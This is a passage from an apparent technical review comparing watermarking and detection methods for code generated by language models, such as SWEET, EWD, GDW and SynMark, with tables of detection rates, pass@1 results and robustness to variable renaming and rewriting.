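This experiment tested only SWEET's detector, not its rule for generating code, so the results don't show which watermark leaves more programs working. A company could also combine the two methods by marking code with SWEET and detecting the mark with EWD.

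*Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tried that combination and added a new detector. The detector scores each token by the log of the ratio of its probability with the watermark to its probability without it, then adds up the scores. If g is the total probability of the green tokens before marking, a green token scores δ − log(1 + (e^δ − 1)g) and a red one scores −log(1 + (e^δ − 1)g).

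Under KGW, this scoring can turn a low-entropy token into strong evidence. Suppose a red token has a probability of 99%, and δ is 2. If the program contains that token, the score is −0.06. If it contains a green token instead, the score is +1.94, because a green token would rarely appear there without a watermark. SWEET's detector would discard the position in both cases. In code marked by SWEET, low-entropy positions have no added bias, so any gain must come from scoring the marked positions better.

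The gain was still large. The next table gives the detection rates for SWEET-marked code from StarCoder2-7B at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | HumanEval, with prompt | MBPP, with prompt | HumanEval, generic prompt | MBPP, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 32.2% | 37.1% | 19.8% | 9.3% |
| EWD | 38.8% | 32.8% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.7% | 59.0% | 25.9% | 25.4% |

Huang and colleagues prove that no detector can catch more marked text than theirs at a given false positive rate. The proof assumes that the detector has the prompt and that unmarked text follows the model's own probabilities, which human code does only roughly. Without the prompt, their detector caught less than half as much marked text. Renaming variables also reduced detection. After half the variables in KGW-marked MBPP programs were renamed, their detector caught 14.8% of the programs at a 1%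 false positive rate, and EWD caught 15.9%.

### Estimating entropy without the original model

All these improved detectors run a language model over the code. Gu and colleagues designed Invisible Entropy to avoid handing the original model to outside checkers. A detector doesn't need the exact entropy, only whether it is above the threshold, and a very small model can learn to predict that:

1. The software turns the tokens written so far back into plain text and splits them again for a small embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers. This lets one system work with language models that divide text differently.
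2. The embedding model summarises the text, using only the most recent part if it is too long.
3. A small neural network, the entropy tagger, predicts whether the next token's entropy is low or high. It learned this from examples that the original model had labelled.
4. The software marks or counts the token only if the prediction is "high".

The embedding model and tagger together have 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's 15.5 billion. Gu and colleagues first tried to predict the entropy itself, but found that much harder than predicting a yes-or-no answer.

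Invisible Entropy also chooses a threshold for each program. It starts with a high threshold and lowers it in steps of 0.3, stopping when a further step would mark a larger share of the tokens but produce fewer green ones. In the paper's example, the code had 7 green tokens at a threshold of 0.9, 63 at 0.6 and 26 at 0.3, so the search stopped at 0.6. Adding the same search to SWEET improved its results too.

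The table shows the main results with StarCoder, at a false positive rate below 5%. Without a watermark, pass@1 was 33.4% on HumanEval and 37.8% on MBPP.

| Method | Parameters used in detection | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval TPR | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | none | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 15.5 billion | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| EWD | 15.5 billion | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
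| Invisible Entropy | 130 million | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

Invisible Entropy's detection rate differed from SWEET's by less than one percentage point on both benchmarks, and it produced slightly fewer working programs. The HumanEval result is more convincing because the tagger was trained on MBPP. The table is less useful for ranking the other methods, because Gu and colleagues averaged SWEET's results over several thresholds but ran KGW at its best published setting. KGW's high detection rate on MBPP also came with the lowest pass@1.

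In the same study, Invisible Entropy and EWD kept an AUROC of around 0.9 as the researchers renamed more variables, while SWEET's fell below 0.8. Rewriting the code with a paraphrasing model called Dipper lowered AUROC much further, to 0.590 for SWEET, 0.621 for KGW, 0.647 for Invisible Entropy and 0.666 for EWD. Dipper was trained mainly on ordinary prose, so it is an unusual choice for rewriting code, and Gu and colleagues advise caution about these figures.

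With the tagger, an outside checker no longer needs the original model but still needs the secret rule that generates the green lists. The checker could use that rule to forge the watermark.

### Choosing positions by grammar

*Marking Code Without Breaking It* argues against selecting tokens by entropy and proposes STONE, a watermark that skips keywords and other syntax tokens whatever their entropy. It reports that STONE preserved correctness and remained detectable in Python, C++ and Java. Using a fixed list of syntax tokens also removes the need for an entropy threshold. But it leaves fewer tokens to carry the mark, and many of those are names that a programmer can change.

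Yu and colleagues use grammar more selectively in their Grammar-Driven Watermark (GDW). At each step, GDW builds a green list as KGW does, and a parser works out which tokens could legally come next. Green tokens that would break the grammar get no bias. The other green tokens get the usual bias δ if they are syntax, and 2δ if they are names or literal values. The parser has to allow for unfinished words. In Python, "return" may be a complete keyword or the start of a name such as "return_value", so GDW keeps the tokens that fit either reading.

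GDW's detector uses the same weighted formula as EWD but weights tokens by their role, giving syntax tokens a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 2. It therefore needs neither the model nor the prompt. Parsing makes generation about 14% slower than with no watermark, compared with 5% for SWEET.

### GDW's comparison with SWEET

Yu and colleagues tested GDW against SWEET, KGW and four other watermarks in Python, Java and Go. They varied each watermark's strength, plotted F1 against pass@1, and averaged F1 over the pass@1 range that all the methods covered. A higher average means a better trade-off. The table shows part of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. MBPP+ is an extended version of MBPP.

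| Method | HumanEval, sampling | HumanEval, beam search | MBPP+, sampling | MBPP+, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.745 | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.857 |
| SWEET | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.757 | 0.768 |
| EWD | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| STONE | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| GDW | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.876 |

With sampling, which draws each token at random, SWEET beat KGW in 8 of 10 combinations of model and benchmark. Beam search instead follows several possible continuations at once, five in this study, and keeps the most probable text overall. With beam search, SWEET beat KGW in none of 10 combinations, and it also lost all three tests on a larger 7-billion-parameter model.

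Yu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but beam search may let KGW's mark spread into low-entropy positions. KGW lowers the probability of a nearly forced token when it is red, so the search may select an earlier token that makes the forced tokens after it green. KGW's detector counts those tokens, while SWEET neither marks nor counts them. EWD's results fit this explanation. EWD scores KGW-marked code but gives low-entropy tokens little weight, and it did worse than KGW's plain count in 7 of the 10 beam-search settings.

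The settings may also have put SWEET at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues used a single entropy threshold of 0.7 for every model and language, although Lee and colleagues had found that the best threshold varies widely between models. The share of green tokens, γ, also mattered. In a beam-search test with StarCoder2-3B on HumanEval, KGW scored 0.849 and SWEET 0.734 with γ at 0.5, but the gap narrowed to 0.774 against 0.754 with γ at 0.25. GDW came first in all 23 settings, but its designers ran the comparison and had chosen its extra bias for names and values after trying four options on one of the benchmarks.

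The F1 scores probably come from whichever detection threshold gave the highest F1, although the paper describes them as F1 at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, a useless detector would catch 1% of marked programs and have an F1 of about 0.02, yet no score in the comparison is below 0.666. That minimum is close to the 0.667 a detector would score by flagging everything if half the programs were marked. If the threshold was chosen to maximize F1, a useless detector would score 0.667, STONE was barely detectable in Python, and SWEET's 0.742 is less than a quarter of the way from useless to perfect. The scores would then not show how the methods perform when false accusations must be rare.

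Each average also covers settings that few providers would choose. In the table's beam-search test on HumanEval, pass@1 ranges from 46.3% down to 13.4%, and the average gives every setting equal weight, including those that break most programs.

The same doubts apply to the test of small edits, which used beam search with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on HumanEval. Renaming variables lowered SWEET's score from 0.754 to 0.687 and KGW's only from 0.852 to 0.834. SWEET lost about three-quarters of its margin above 0.667, while KGW lost a tenth. This result contradicts Lee and colleagues' renaming test, in which SWEET stayed ahead, though that test used sampling and a different benchmark.

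KGW also scored well when the researchers inserted print statements (0.824, against 0.703 for SWEET). Under the other five edits, which included removing comments and adding code that never runs, both methods scored between 0.68 and 0.72, within 0.02 of each other. Replacing the values True and False hurt KGW far more than renaming the variables did, even though most short programs contain few such values. The editing tool may have made other changes too, such as reformatting the code.

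### Other places for the mark

SWaRL, from Javidnia and colleagues, is among the recent methods that differ more from SWEET. It trains the model itself to watermark its code, rewarding code that passes tests and that a second, smaller model identifies as the first model's output. The smaller model is trained at the same time and later serves as the detector. SWaRL had higher pass@1 than SWEET on all four benchmarks, for example 58.2% against 42.0% on HumanEval, but SWEET had higher AUROC on three of them. SWaRL's HumanEval score also exceeded the unmarked model's 55.2%, probably because of the extra training on passing tests, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the watermark.

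Javidnia and colleagues also had two other models rewrite the programs. On HumanEval, SWEET's AUROC fell from 0.798 to about 0.71, still slightly above SWaRL's. On MBPP, it fell from 0.898 to 0.787 with one model and 0.747 with the other, while SWaRL scored 0.819 and 0.884 respectively. SWEET lost much less here than in the earlier study, where rewriting left it close to chance, so the result depends heavily on how thoroughly the model rewrites the code.

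Renaming disrupts SWEET partly because each green list depends on the previous token. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) makes the lists depend on the program's meaning instead. A small network, trained on pairs of equivalent programs, learns to assign the same label to the same point in both versions. This label, combined with a secret key, determines which tokens to favour. SynMark hides an eight-bit message, which could identify a model or user. After the researchers renamed every identifier, the detector recovered 82% to 84% of the bits on two models, compared with 50% for guessing. At 82% per bit, all eight bits would be correct about a fifth of the time if the errors were independent. Restructuring the code reduced recovery further, to 64% on a third model. The study did not test SWEET, and it measured recovery only on watermarked code, so it gives no false positive rate to compare with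 SWEET's.

A watermark can also be added after the code is written, without access to the model. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) hides a 24-bit identifier in naming styles, such as "num_val" or "NumVal", and in the choice between equivalent expressions, such as "a < b" and "b > a". Each bit is repeated in several places so the detector can take a majority vote, and an error-correcting code fixes some of the remaining errors. In tests on 1,750 Python files, the detector found the watermark in every unedited file with no false positives, and it recovered the identifier 97.6% of the time after eight variables were renamed.

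The method needs enough places to hide at least 32 bits, and the paper's own short example, a function that checks for prime numbers, has only about four. Many of the programs in SWEET's tests would be too small. Some swaps also require care because, in Python, "a + b" and "b + a" give the same result for numbers but not for text. If another model rewrites the program from scratch, it makes all these choices again and the identifier is lost.
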